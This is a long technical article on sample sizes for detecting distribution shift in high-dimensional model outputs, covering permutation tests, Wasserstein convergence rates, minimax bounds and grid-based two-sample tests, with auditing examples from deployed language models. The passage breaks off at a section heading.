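# How many samples it takes to detect distribution shift in high-dimensional model outputs

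## The detection problem and how samples are counted

Distribution shift, or drift, is a change in the probability distribution from which a machine-learning model's inputs, outputs or internal activations come. A language model served over the internet may drift because the company running it has retrained it, stored its weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or introduced a fault into its servers. An image classifier may drift because a hospital has bought a new scanner. An engineer or outside auditor has to decide whether the distribution has changed by comparing some outputs from before the suspected change with some from after it, because nobody can observe the distribution itself.

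Statisticians call this the two-sample problem. The reference sample consists of n outputs from a distribution P, and the new sample consists of outputs from a distribution Q. A two-sample test takes both samples and either raises an alarm or does not. How large n must be depends on the kind of output, the size of change that matters and, often most strongly, how the test compares the samples.

### What the samples contain

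A classifier with ten classes returns ten probabilities for each image. A text embedding is a vector, usually with several hundred coordinates, that a model computes from a passage so that similar passages have nearby vectors. An activation vector records the values inside one layer of a network as it processes an input, and in a large language model it can have thousands of coordinates. Each of these outputs is a point in a high-dimensional space where the distance between two points is meaningful.

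Completions, the texts that a language model writes in reply to a prompt, are strings of tokens (words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary). In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked how a customer could find out whether a company that rents out access to a model is running the one it advertises. Their example is Llama-3, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, with completions of 250 tokens. Each prompt then has 128,256^250 possible completions, a number with 1,278 digits. Comparing how often each completion occurs in the two samples is impractical, because small samples may contain no completion twice, even when both come from the same model. A workable test therefore needs a way to measure similarity between outputs that are not identical. Gao and colleagues expect the real distributions to be concentrated on far fewer completions, since only a few tokens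 are likely at each position.

The standard sample-size results assume independent draws. For a language model, each draw is a fresh completion of a prompt picked at random from a fixed collection. Both samples must use the same prompt collection and decoding settings, or a detected shift may only reflect a change the auditor made. Twenty outputs from one conversation are not independent draws. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual correction for students who share a classroom, which also applies here. With m observations per group and a correlation ρ within groups, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95.

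Deployed systems produce such clusters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for its Claude models to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so if one request went to a wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too. A thousand requests from fifty such users hold less information than a thousand requests from a thousand different users.

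### False alarms and missed changes

A test can raise a false alarm when P = Q, or miss a real difference between P and Q. Its level is the probability of a false alarm, and its power is the probability of detecting a given change. The conventional choices are a level of 5% and a power of 80%. Naqvi and colleagues trace them to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who reasoned that a false alarm is about four times as serious as a miss. Cohen offered this ratio as a default for behavioural research, and someone monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour might well reverse it.

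A test's power is defined only for a specified change. However many outputs the auditor collects, some Q lies so close to P that no test could reliably tell them apart. Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, therefore test the hypothesis P = Q against the hypothesis that P and Q are at least ε apart, and they require the stated power against every such pair. A claim about sample size is incomplete unless it specifies ε and the distance that ε refers to.

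### The permutation test

To keep the level at 5%, the auditor has to know how different two samples tend to look when nothing has changed. The permutation test estimates this from the data. Tran and Schreuder's version works as follows.

1. Choose a statistic, meaning any number that grows as the samples look less alike, such as the absolute difference between their averages. Compute it on the two real samples.
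2. Pool all the outputs and drop the labels "reference" and "new".
3. Shuffle the pool, label the first n outputs "reference" and the rest "new", and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times, say 999, and add the value from the real, unshuffled order to the list, which makes 1,000 values.
5. Raise an alarm if the real value is among the 50 largest.

If P = Q, every assignment of the labels is equally likely. The real value is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, and has a 5% chance of falling in the top 50 (ties can only lower it). This is why the list includes the unshuffled order. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, stress that this 5% limit holds for any statistic and any sample size.

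Suppose a toxicity classifier scores three old outputs at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three new ones at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the averages differ by 0.5. There are 20 ways to split the six scores into two labelled groups of three, and two of them, the real split and its mirror image, give a difference that large. The p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the real one, which here is 2/20, or 10%. A test at the 5% level therefore does not detect a shift, although the two samples do not overlap. With four outputs on each side there are 70 splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 3%, and the test can detect a shift. With 100 on each side there are about 9 × 10^58 splits, too many to check, so step 4 uses random shuffles.

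The older way to set a threshold is to work out the statistic's distribution for very large samples, which is risky in high dimension. Kim and colleagues simulated one two-sample statistic 1,000 times with 100 observations per sample and no difference between the distributions, using 5, 100, and 10,000 possible categories. The shape of the statistic's distribution depended heavily on the number of categories, so a threshold that suits 5 categories may be wrong for 10,000. An auditor who can draw freely from the reference model can instead draw both samples from P, compute the statistic, and repeat this 1,000 times, as Gao and colleagues did for their main experiments. This takes many more reference outputs than shuffling, but shuffling may reduce power.

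The exact guarantee covers only the hypothesis P = Q. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) deals with the case where the two distributions differ but share a parameter such as the mean. In that case, the ordinary permutation test's false-alarm rate can exceed its nominal level. An alarm from a permutation test on average response length is therefore evidence that the distributions differ in some way, but not necessarily that the average length has changed.

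Since shuffling fixes the false-alarm rate at any n, sample size is a question about power, and power depends on the statistic.

### The Wasserstein distance

An obvious candidate for the statistic is a distance between distributions, and the Wasserstein distance has the plainest physical meaning. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, introduce it through a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781: how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume with the least total carrying. A plan for the move is a coupling, which is a joint distribution for a pair (X, Y) such that X on its own has distribution P and Y on its own has distribution Q. The Wasserstein distance of order p is

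W_p(P, Q) = ( min E[ ‖X − Y‖^p ] )^(1/p),

where the minimum runs over all couplings. W1 is the least average distance that the mass has to travel. W2 squares the distances first, so long moves weigh more.

Suppose a safety filter marks each output 0 (acceptable) or 1 (flagged), and flags 10% of outputs under P and 30% under Q. A coupling is then a two-by-two table with row totals 0.9 and 0.1 and column totals 0.7 and 0.3. The mass a that stays at 0 determines the rest of the table, and the totals restrict it to between 0.6 and 0.7. Mass 0.9 − a moves from 0 to 1 and mass 0.7 − a moves from 1 to 0, each over a distance of 1, so the average distance is 1.6 − 2a. This is smallest at a = 0.7, where no mass moves from 1 to 0, so W1 = 0.2. Pairing the outputs at random would give a = 0.63 and an average distance of 0.34. The table with a = 0.7 is also optimal for W2, which equals √0.2, or about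 0.45. If the flagged outputs were 10 units away from the acceptable ones instead of 1, W1 would be 2, although the probabilities would be unchanged.

Another small example from Chewi and colleagues shows why the definition needs couplings rather than a rule that sends each point to one destination. Let P put all its mass at 0, and let Q put half at −1 and half at 1. No such rule turns P into Q, because the mass at 0 has to split. A coupling can split it, and each half moves a distance of 1, so W1 = 1. The two distributions have the same mean, so a test that compared means would have no power beyond its false-alarm rate.

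W1 also has a second definition, its dual form. Call a function f 1-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y, that is, if its value never changes faster than its argument moves. Then

W1(P, Q) = max ( average of f under P − average of f under Q ),

where the maximum runs over all 1-Lipschitz functions. In the words of *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026), W1 measures "how differently the two laws integrate all Lipschitz test functions". The two forms check each other, as *Functional Analysis* (2021) points out: any coupling gives an upper bound on W1, any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound, and if the bounds agree both are optimal. For the safety filter, f(x) = −x has average −0.1 under P and −0.3 under Q. The difference is 0.2, which matches the coupling. For the mass that splits, f(x) = −|x| has averages 0 and −1, and again the bounds agree.

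W1 is appealing for monitoring largely because of its dual form. If W1 between two sets of embeddings is at most 0.05, then the average of any score that is 1-Lipschitz in the embedding differs by at most 0.05 between them, including scores not yet devised. Such a broad guarantee takes many samples to establish. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that in d dimensions the sampling error of W1 can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d).

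### Estimating, testing and locating a change

An auditor with samples from two distributions, P and Q, may want to know whether they differ, how far apart they are, or what exactly has changed. People often confuse these tasks, but they can require very different numbers of samples.

A test only has to decide whether P and Q differ, so it can use a statistic that estimates the distance between them badly. The distance between two finite samples is almost never zero even if P = Q, so it may be far higher than the true distance. But the shuffled samples in a permutation test are the same size, so their distances are too high by much the same amount, and the test only checks whether the observed distance is unusually large compared with theirs.

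Locating a change takes more than detecting it. In early August 2025, some Claude users began to report worse answers. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and eventually found three faults: one in request routing, one in a server configuration that corrupted token generation, and one in a compiler. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, and the reports pointed to no single cause. A two-sample test with perfect power would have shown in August that the outputs had changed, but the engineers would still have had to find all three faults.

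### A yardstick in one dimension

The case that needs the fewest samples is a useful baseline for comparing the others. Suppose the auditor reduces each output to one number, such as a toxicity score, and that a change moves the average score by δ standard deviations without changing the spread. Each sample contains n independent outputs.

Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of √(2/n). If nothing has changed, the difference is approximately normal around 0 and exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction 5% of the time, so that is where the alarm threshold goes. If the shift is real, the difference is approximately normal around δ. A normal variable lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. For 80% power, then, δ must lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

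δ = (1.96 + 0.84) √(2/n), which gives n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ² = 15.68/δ².

For δ = 0.2 this is 392 outputs in each sample. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the same formula for clinical trials and note its main consequence, that halving the effect quadruples the required sample. The normal approximation introduces little error. In their example, a fall in blood pressure of 0.7 standard deviations, the formula gives 33 patients per group and a more exact calculation gives 34. The sample size also stays manageable at stricter error rates, rising from 392 to about 744 for a level of 1% and a power of 90%.

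Estimation and testing need widely different numbers of samples only in high dimensions. In one dimension, both numbers scale as 1/δ². Naqvi and colleagues calculate that 193 observations per group are enough to estimate a difference in means to within ±0.2 standard deviations with 95% confidence, about half the number needed to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power.

A change often touches only some of the outputs. Let a fraction f of them come from a distribution whose average score is δ higher, while the rest stay as they were. The overall average then moves by only fδ, and

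n = 15.68/(fδ)².

If the shift affects only a fraction f of the new outputs, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1/f². With δ = 0.2 and f = 0.1, each sample must contain 39,200 outputs. About 3,900 of the new outputs are then affected, ten times as many as the full shift required, because the unaffected outputs add noise but no signal.

| Shift δ in affected outputs | All outputs affected | 10% affected | 1% affected |
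|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 1,568 | 156,800 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 6,272 | 627,200 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 39,200 | 3,920,000 |

*Outputs needed in each sample at a level of 5% and a power of 80%.*

Anthropic's routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on August 5, and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. As an illustration, if misrouting lowered a quality score by half a standard deviation, detecting it would have taken 980,000 requests per sample at the initial rate and 2,450 at the peak. Anthropic partly blames the difficulty of detection on its reliance on noisy evaluations. Noise lowers δ in the formula, so doubling a score's standard deviation halves δ and quadruples the sample needed.

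The 1/f² law applies when comparing averages, and some partial changes are much easier to detect. The token-generation fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Suppose such outputs never occur in the reference sample and make up 0.8% of the new one. Six of them are enough for an alarm at the 5% level, because chance alone would put all six in the same sample only once in 32 times. A new sample of about 1,000 outputs has an 80% probability of containing at least six. In this case n grows as 1/f, but the tester must already know what to count. Anthropic added its check for unexpected characters after the fault had occurred.

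## Two samples from one distribution: how fast the Wasserstein distance falls

When an auditor reduces each output to one number, the noise in a comparison shrinks as n^(−1/2). If the auditor keeps the whole output vector and computes the Wasserstein distance between the two samples, the noise can shrink far more slowly. This is clearest when P = Q, because the true distance is then zero and any computed distance is sampling error.

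The empirical distribution P_n puts mass 1/n on each of n outputs drawn from P. The plug-in estimate is the Wasserstein distance between two empirical distributions, but most theorems concern the distance between P_n and P itself. For W1, the distance between two samples of size n from P is on average between one and two times the distance from P_n to P. The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality, since the distance between two samples is at most the sum of their distances from P. The lower bound holds because averaging the second empirical distribution over all its possible draws gives P, and because W1 is convex, this averaging cannot increase the distance.

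### Three rates

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bounded this error for every order p and every dimension d. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, give the version for distributions on the cube [−1, 1]^d. The average of W_p(P_n, P) is at most c_p √d times

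- n^(−1/2p) if d < 2p,
- n^(−1/2p) (log n)^(1/p) if d = 2p,
- n^(−1/d) if d > 2p,

where c_p depends only on p. For W1, this means n^(−1/2) in one dimension, an extra logarithm in two, and n^(−1/d) from three dimensions up. For W2, the rate is n^(−1/4) up to three dimensions, and n^(−1/d) takes over from five. Outputs need not lie in a bounded region. For W1 in three or more dimensions, Fournier and Guillin's theorem covers every distribution with a finite variance.

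The n^(−1/2p) rate comes from distributions with a gap. Suppose half of all outputs are at −1 and half at 1. In a sample of n, the proportion at 1 differs from one half by order n^(−1/2), and that much mass has to move a distance of 2. The average p-th power of the distance moved is then of order n^(−1/2), and taking the p-th root gives n^(−1/2p). *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (Divol, 2021) rules out gaps by requiring a density that stays between two positive bounds, on a cube whose opposite faces are joined. The rate is then n^(−1/d) for every p, so W2 in three dimensions falls as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/4). In high dimension, the rate is n^(−1/d) even without this assumption.

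### Why n points leave most of the space empty

In the late 1960s Richard Dudley proved that if P has a density in d dimensions, W1(P_n, P) cannot fall faster than n^(−1/d), because n points cannot lie close to most of a d-dimensional region.

Let P be uniform on a cube of side 1, and measure the distance between two points by their largest coordinate difference. The points within r of a given sample point fill a cube of side 2r, with volume (2r)^d. Around n sample points, such cubes fill at most n(2r)^d. Choose r so that this equals one half, which gives r = ½(2n)^(−1/d). At least half the mass of P then lies farther than r from every sample point and has to travel at least r to reach one, so

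W1(P_n, P) ≥ r/2 = ¼ (2n)^(−1/d).

With a million samples, this lower bound is 0.06 at d = 10 and 0.25 at d = 768.

The argument doesn't depend on the points being random. Weed and Bach point out that it holds for any distribution on at most n points, whatever their locations and weights, so choosing the points carefully would improve only the constant. Replacing the sample with something other than n points, such as a fitted density, doesn't help either unless one assumes more about P. *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) gave the first lower bounds that apply to every possible estimator of a distribution, and the worst-case rate is essentially the same as for the sample.

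### Why the error is no worse than that

The matching upper bound comes from building a transport plan that turns P_n into P and adding up its cost. Weed and Bach use nested partitions, an idea that several authors found independently. For the unit cube, the construction is as follows.

1. Halve every side of the cube, which gives 2^d cells. Halve the sides of each cell again, and continue. After j rounds there are 2^(dj) cells of side 2^(−j).
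2. Move mass between the largest cells until each holds the right amount. Then do the same for the smaller cells inside each of them, and so on down.
3. Work out how much mass moves in round j. A cell with probability q should hold a share q of the sample, and the actual share misses by about √(q/n). Over m cells these errors add up to at most √(m/n), which is 2^(dj/2)/√n.
4. Multiply by the distance. Mass that moves in round j stays inside one cell of the previous round, so it travels at most 2 × 2^(−j). The cost of the round is at most 2 × 2^(j(d/2 − 1))/√n.

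The exponent j(d/2 − 1) explains all three rates for W1. In one dimension it is negative, so the first few rounds account for most of the total, which is of order n^(−1/2). In two dimensions it is zero, so every round adds the same amount, and the rate gains a logarithm because the number of rounds needed is proportional to log n. From three dimensions up, each round adds more than the one before. The best plan stops when there are about n cells, one per sample point. Each cell then has side n^(−1/d), and the last round and the remaining movement inside the cells each add about that much.

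In high dimensions, the error therefore comes almost entirely from fine detail. In 20 dimensions, halving each side of the cube once gives 2^20 cells, or about a million, so a million outputs are enough for only one round of halving. In 768 dimensions, a common length for a text embedding, the first round gives more than 10^231 cells.

### What the rate means in numbers

Dropping the constants and keeping only the rate for W1 gives the following errors, in units of the side of the cube.

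| Dimension d | Error at n = 1,000 | Error at n = 1,000,000 | Samples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 10^10 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 10^20 |
| 768 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 10^768 |

Halving the error takes 2^d times as many samples, which is 1,024 times as many at d = 10 and about a million times as many at d = 20. If an auditor draws two batches of a million outputs each from an unchanged model whose outputs fill 20 dimensions, the measured distance will be around 0.5. A change that moved every output by 0.05 would have a true distance of 0.05, a tenth of what the auditor measures when the model hasn't changed.

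These figures are rough, because a constant c in front of n^(−1/d) multiplies the required sample size by c^d. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit constants for regions of diameter 1. With distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, the upper constant for W1 lies between 1.8 and 2.5 from four dimensions up. For the uniform distribution and large n, the constant is at least 0.44. At d = 10, these constants put the sample size for an average error of 0.1 between 6 million and 4 trillion. The 10^10 in the table lies inside that range but is too rough to plan a study around. At d = 100, Fournier's upper bound stays above 1, the largest distance possible, until n passes 10^29, so it is uninformative for any sample a person could collect.

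With ordinary Euclidean distance, his upper constants are between 4 and 7 in eight or more dimensions, for a region of diameter 1. A cube of side 1 has a larger diameter, √d, which is about 28 at d = 768. Whether an error of 0.5 is large therefore depends on the spread of the outputs and the size of the shift, measured in the same units.

### No estimator of the distance escapes

The obstacle so far is to estimating the whole distribution, but an auditor only wants one number, the distance between P and Q. Statisticians can often estimate a single number, such as the integral of a squared density, far more accurately than the distribution behind it. Until 2019, the best lower bound on the error in estimating a Wasserstein distance was of order n^(−3/(2d)), which did not rule out a much better method than the plug-in estimate. In 20 dimensions, such a method might have needed about 10^13 samples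 for an error of 0.1, compared with 10^20 for the plug-in estimate.

Two independent results closed almost all of that gap. Liang (2019), in *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric*, proved that every estimator of W1 has a worst-case error of at least order (log log n / log n) n^(−1/d). Niles-Weed and Rigollet proved a slightly stronger bound of order (n log n)^(−1/d), for every p with d > 2p. The extra logarithm hardly matters in high dimension. At d = 20 and n = 1,000,000, it makes the bound 12% smaller than n^(−1/d).

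Niles-Weed and Rigollet's proof turns the problem into one of guessing between two groups of distributions.

1. Spread m points through the region so that neighbours are about m^(−1/d) apart, where m is a large multiple of n log n.
2. Take one group of distributions on these points that are nearly uniform, and another group in which at least a quarter of the mass would have to move to make them uniform. Assign the weights to the points at random, so that points with too much mass usually have points with too little nearby.
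3. Draw n outputs. Since there are far more points than draws, most points never appear, and few appear more than once or twice. By choosing groups whose weights agree in many of their moments (the averages of their powers), Niles-Weed and Rigollet ensure that the pattern of repeats looks nearly the same for both. No test can then do much better than guess.
4. Compare the Wasserstein distances to the uniform distribution. They differ between the groups by an amount of order m^(−1/d). An estimator with a smaller error than this would tell the groups apart, which step 3 rules out.

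The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not mean that every pair of distributions is this hard. Its nearly uniform group also includes distributions that differ slightly from uniform, and telling a small difference from a large one takes so many samples. Testing for exact equality is easier, and the next section gives its faster rates.

### Outputs that fill fewer dimensions

The volume argument assumes that outputs spread through all d dimensions, but a trained model's outputs rarely do. Weed and Bach replaced d with a dimension that depends on the distribution. It is defined using the covering number, the smallest number of balls of diameter ε needed to cover a set. A line segment of length 1 needs about 1/ε balls, a square about 1/ε², and an s-dimensional surface about ε^(−s), however many coordinates the surrounding space has. For a distribution, it makes sense to leave out a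 small fraction τ of the mass so that a few stray outputs do not inflate the count.

The Wasserstein dimension has a lower and an upper version. Suppose it takes about ε^(−s) balls of radius ε to cover all but a fraction τ of P's mass. The lower dimension is the exponent s as ε goes to zero and then τ goes to zero. The upper dimension is the smallest s above 2p such that, for small ε, about ε^(−s) balls cover all but a fraction ε^(sp/(s−2p)) of the mass. The average of W_p(P_n, P) falls at least as fast as n^(−1/s) for any s above the upper dimension, and no faster than n^(−1/t) for any t below the lower one. The two dimensions agree for many ordinary distributions. If P has a density on a smooth, bounded surface of dimension k, and k is at least 2p, both equal k.

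If embeddings with 768 coordinates lie on a 20-dimensional surface, the error of the plug-in estimate therefore falls as n^(−1/20), and the auditor doesn't have to find the surface to get this rate. At a million samples, the lower dimension reduces the error from 0.98 to 0.50, which is a large gain but still leaves the distance useless as a measurement. How low the dimension is for language models is an empirical question, covered in the section on their activations.

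Weed and Bach's dimensions describe the limit of very large n, which can mislead. A computer stores every output in finitely many bits, so any distribution of model outputs is discrete, with a lower Wasserstein dimension of zero. That has no bearing on a sample of a million. What matters is how the outputs look at the scale that n points can resolve, and Weed and Bach's finite-sample bounds address this directly. If all outputs lie within 0.01 of a 5-dimensional surface, for example, the error falls at the 5-dimensional rate until n reaches (3 × 0.01)^(−5), or about 41 million, even if the remaining scatter fills hundreds of dimensions. (The surface must satisfy a mild bound on its covering number.)

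### Clustered outputs

Clusters are the simplest case in which the rate changes with n. Suppose that all outputs lie in m balls of radius Δ, inside a region of diameter 1. A chatbot's answers might cluster in this way by topic. Weed and Bach prove that

average of W_p(P_n, P)^p ≤ (9^p + 3) √(m/n), for all n up to m(2Δ)^(−2p).

With m = 10 balls of radius 0.01, the W1 error falls as n^(−1/2) up to 10 × 0.02^(−2) = 25,000 samples, whatever the number of coordinates.

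The constant 9 + 3 = 12 is pessimistic. At n = 25,000 it gives a bound of 0.24, but a direct calculation gives a tighter one. Some clusters hold too many sample points and others too few, so turning P_n into P requires moving the excess mass between clusters. That excess is on average at most ½√(10/25,000), or 0.01, and it travels a distance of at most 1. The rest of the mass stays within its cluster and travels at most 0.02. The total is therefore at most 0.03 on average, compared with 0.99 from the 768-dimensional rate, computed as in the table.

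More data then reduces the error very little. The first part of the error keeps shrinking, but the second part comes from the same high-dimensional problem within each cluster, so in 768 dimensions the total settles near the size of the clusters. The distance can therefore measure only shifts that are large compared with this error. If a retrained model moves 10% of its answers from one topic to another at a distance of 1, W1 changes by 0.1, well above an error of 0.03. If the model's wording changes slightly within each topic, moving every answer by 0.005, the change is too small to distinguish from the error.

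Weed and Bach extend the result to mixtures of normal distributions, replacing the squared radius with the total variance over all coordinates. A cluster that is narrow in every coordinate can therefore be wide in Euclidean distance when there are many coordinates. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 768 coordinates gives a cluster a typical radius of 0.01 × √768, or about 0.28.

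The rate can slow as n grows, so an auditor cannot safely extrapolate from small samples. An error that halves between 1,000 and 4,000 outputs may barely shrink between 100,000 and 400,000. Weed and Bach construct distributions for which the error follows almost any such pattern of slowing decline.

### A large error that hardly varies

The sampling error has two parts, a bias and a fluctuation. The bias is the average distance between two samples from the same distribution, and it is of order n^(−1/d). The fluctuation is how much the distance in one experiment differs from that average, and it is of order n^(−1/2) in every dimension.

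The distance fluctuates little because each output has only a small effect on it. In a region of diameter 1, replacing one of n outputs moves a mass of 1/n, which changes W_p^p by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then gives Weed and Bach's result that W_p(P_n, P)^p exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). For two samples of size n, which together contain 2n outputs, the same argument gives exp(−nt²). With n = 10,000, the distance exceeds its average by more than about 0.017 at most 5% of the time. In 20 dimensions that average is about 0.63, again ignoring constants, so repeated comparisons of an unchanged model with itself would give about 0.63 almost every time.

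This does not require outputs to lie in a bounded region either. Niles-Weed and Rigollet show that W1(P_n, P) fluctuates no more than a normal variable with variance σ²/n for every n if and only if every 1-Lipschitz score of a single output has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with variance σ².

The shuffled distances in a permutation test share this bias and scatter around it by only about n^(−1/2). The alarm threshold is therefore just above the bias, at 0.65 or less in the example, and the auditor does not need to know the dimension or the constants. A fixed threshold does not adjust for the bias, which changes with sample size. In 20 dimensions the bias is 0.71 at n = 1,000 and 0.63 at n = 10,000, so a dashboard that compares a quiet day's distance with a busy day's would show a drift of 0.08 even if the model had not changed.

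The bias still weakens the signal. Suppose a change adds the same vector v to every output. Pair each reference output x with a new output y + v, where y is what the old model would have produced. For any pairing, the average squared distance is

average of ‖x − y‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 v·(x̄ − ȳ),

where x̄ and ȳ are the sample means. The last two terms are the same for every pairing, so the best pairing stays the best, and the last term is zero on average. The expected value of W2² therefore rises by exactly ‖v‖². If W2 is 0.63 without the change and v has length 0.05, then W2² goes from about 0.397 to 0.399 and W2 from 0.630 to 0.632. A real shift of 0.05 raises the measured distance by 0.002.

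With 10,000 outputs per sample, that may well be too small to distinguish from the fluctuation. But the fluctuation shrinks as n^(−1/2), and by the inequality above, about 1.44 million outputs per sample are enough to detect this change at a 5% significance level with 80% power. This assumes that both distributions fit in a region of diameter 1 and that the auditor sets the threshold by repeated draws from the reference model. Reducing the bias to 0.05 in 20 dimensions would take 20^20 outputs, or about 10^26.

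### Assuming a smooth density

The lower bounds hold for the worst distributions, so one way around them is to exclude those. Liang considered densities on the unit cube with β bounded derivatives. If the density is smooth, its value in the empty space between sample points cannot differ much from its value nearby, and an estimator can fill the gaps by spreading each point over its surroundings. The best possible rate for W1 is then

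n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)),

up to a factor of log log n / log n. With β = 0 this is n^(−1/d) again, and as β grows it approaches n^(−1/2).

To benefit from the smoothness, the auditor has to use an estimator designed for it, such as one that fits a smooth density to each sample and computes the distance between the two fits. The plug-in estimate, which is the distance between the raw samples, falls only as n^(−1/d) even for the uniform distribution, which is as smooth as a density can be.

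In theory, smoothness greatly reduces the number of samples needed in moderate dimensions. Ignoring constants, if the density has two bounded derivatives, an error of 0.1 takes about 46,000 samples at d = 10 instead of 10^10, and 10^8 at d = 20 instead of 10^20. In 768 dimensions, two derivatives barely help, and a million samples still leave an error of 0.95. Even a rate of n^(−1/4) would require 382 bounded derivatives there.

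Liang's rate is less attractive in high dimensions because its constant depends on M, a single bound on the density and its derivatives. If a distribution occupies only the middle half of each coordinate's range, its mass sits in a fraction 2^(−d) of the cube, so its density must reach at least 2^d somewhere. M is then at least a million at d = 20 and above 10^231 at d = 768. Liang's condition also fails when outputs have low intrinsic dimension. Outputs on a 20-dimensional surface in a 768-dimensional space, for example, have no density in that space, so the rate does not apply to them unless the auditor first finds coordinates on the surface.

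### Blurring the distance

The other way out is to change the distance. Entropic regularisation adds a penalty to the transport problem:

OT_ε(P, Q) = min ( E[ ‖X − Y‖² ] + ε × KL ),

where the minimum again runs over all couplings, and KL is the relative entropy between the coupling and the one that pairs outputs at random. The penalty favours couplings that spread each output's mass over many destinations. Because of the penalty, OT_ε(P, P) is generally not zero, so practitioners subtract ½ OT_ε(P, P) and ½ OT_ε(Q, Q) to get the Sinkhorn divergence, which is zero when P = Q. It takes its name from the fast algorithm that computes it.

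In 2017 Weed and Bach left open whether such distances converge faster than the Wasserstein distance in high dimension. They do for a fixed ε and bounded outputs, where the sampling error falls as n^(−1/2) in every dimension. The constant still depends on the dimension, and the nested partitions show roughly how. Spreading mass over a distance of √ε raises the transport cost about as much as it lowers the penalty, so the coupling blurs everything finer than √ε, and only the ε^(−d/2) cells of side √ε count. The amount of misplaced mass is about √(ε^(−d/2)/n), and correcting it at that scale has a transport cost of about ε per unit of mass. The error is therefore about ε × √(ε^(−d/2)/n), which falls to the size of ε only when n reaches the number of cells. With a blur of √ε = 0.1 in 20 dimensions, that number is 10^20, the same as for the plug-in estimate. With a blur of 0.5 it is about a million,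 which is feasible, but the divergence then barely detects changes over distances shorter than half the side of the cube.

No choice of ε avoids this trade-off if the aim is to estimate the Wasserstein distance itself, because Niles-Weed and Rigollet's lower bound covers every estimator, including one that goes through a Sinkhorn divergence. An auditor can still use a large ε and accept that the result is a different distance. As ε grows, the best coupling approaches random pairing, and the Sinkhorn divergence approaches

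E‖X − Y‖² − ½ E‖X − X′‖² − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖²,

where X′ and Y′ are further independent draws from P and Q. The variances cancel, and what remains is the squared distance between the two means. That is cheap to estimate, but it is zero for the earlier example in which all the mass at 0 splits into halves at −1 and 1.

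## Asking only whether two distributions differ

If an auditor only needs to know whether P and Q differ, fewer samples will do than for measuring the distance between them, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension. Let the outputs lie in a d-dimensional cube of side Δ, and let ε be the W1 difference that the auditor wants to detect. Do Ba, Nguyen and colleagues (2011), in *Sublinear Time Algorithms for Earth Mover's Distance*, worked out the cost of three tasks in high dimension (earth mover's distance is computer scientists' name for W1):

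- Estimating the distance between two unknown distributions to within ε takes about (Δ/ε)^d samples.
- Testing whether two unknown distributions are equal or more than ε apart takes about (Δ/ε)^(2d/3) samples.
- Testing one unknown distribution against a fully known reference, which statisticians call a goodness-of-fit test, takes about (Δ/ε)^(d/2) samples.

In 12 dimensions, with ε equal to a tenth of the side, these come to 10^12, 10^8 and 10^6 samples, with constants dropped.

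### Counting outputs in grids

Do Ba and colleagues' two-sample test never computes a Wasserstein distance. It compares counts in a series of grids.

1. Lay a grid with cells of side Δ/2 over the cube, then a grid with cells of side Δ/4, and so on, until the cells have side ε/(2d). With d = 12 and Δ/ε = 10, this takes about eight grids.
2. In each grid, replace every output by the cell that contains it, and count how many outputs of each sample fall in each cell.
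3. For each grid, run a two-sample test on the counts, treating the cells as unordered categories.
4. Raise an alarm if the test rejects for any grid.

This works because a large Wasserstein distance has to show up in at least one grid. Define the ℓ1 distance between two distributions over categories as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which runs from 0 to 2. Do Ba and colleagues measure the distance between outputs by adding up the coordinate differences, and for that choice

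W1(P, Q) ≤ ε/2 + d × (sum over grids i of (Δ/2^(i−1)) × ℓ1 distance in grid i).

The reasoning is the same as for the nested partitions in the previous section, where correcting the counts in one grid moves mass only within the cells of the grid before it. If W1 exceeds ε, the sum must be at least ε/2, so the term for at least one grid must be at least its share of ε/2.

A grid with cells of side r has (Δ/r)^d cells, and the test has to detect an ℓ1 distance of about ε/r. When the grid is coarse, there are few cells but the test has to detect a small difference in their counts, because mass that crosses the whole cube adds a lot to W1. A finer grid has far more cells, though the difference to detect is larger. In the finest grid, where r = ε, the test has to detect a change that affects a sizeable share of the mass, spread over (Δ/ε)^d cells. From four dimensions up, this grid determines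 how many samples the two-sample test needs.

### Why coincidences are enough

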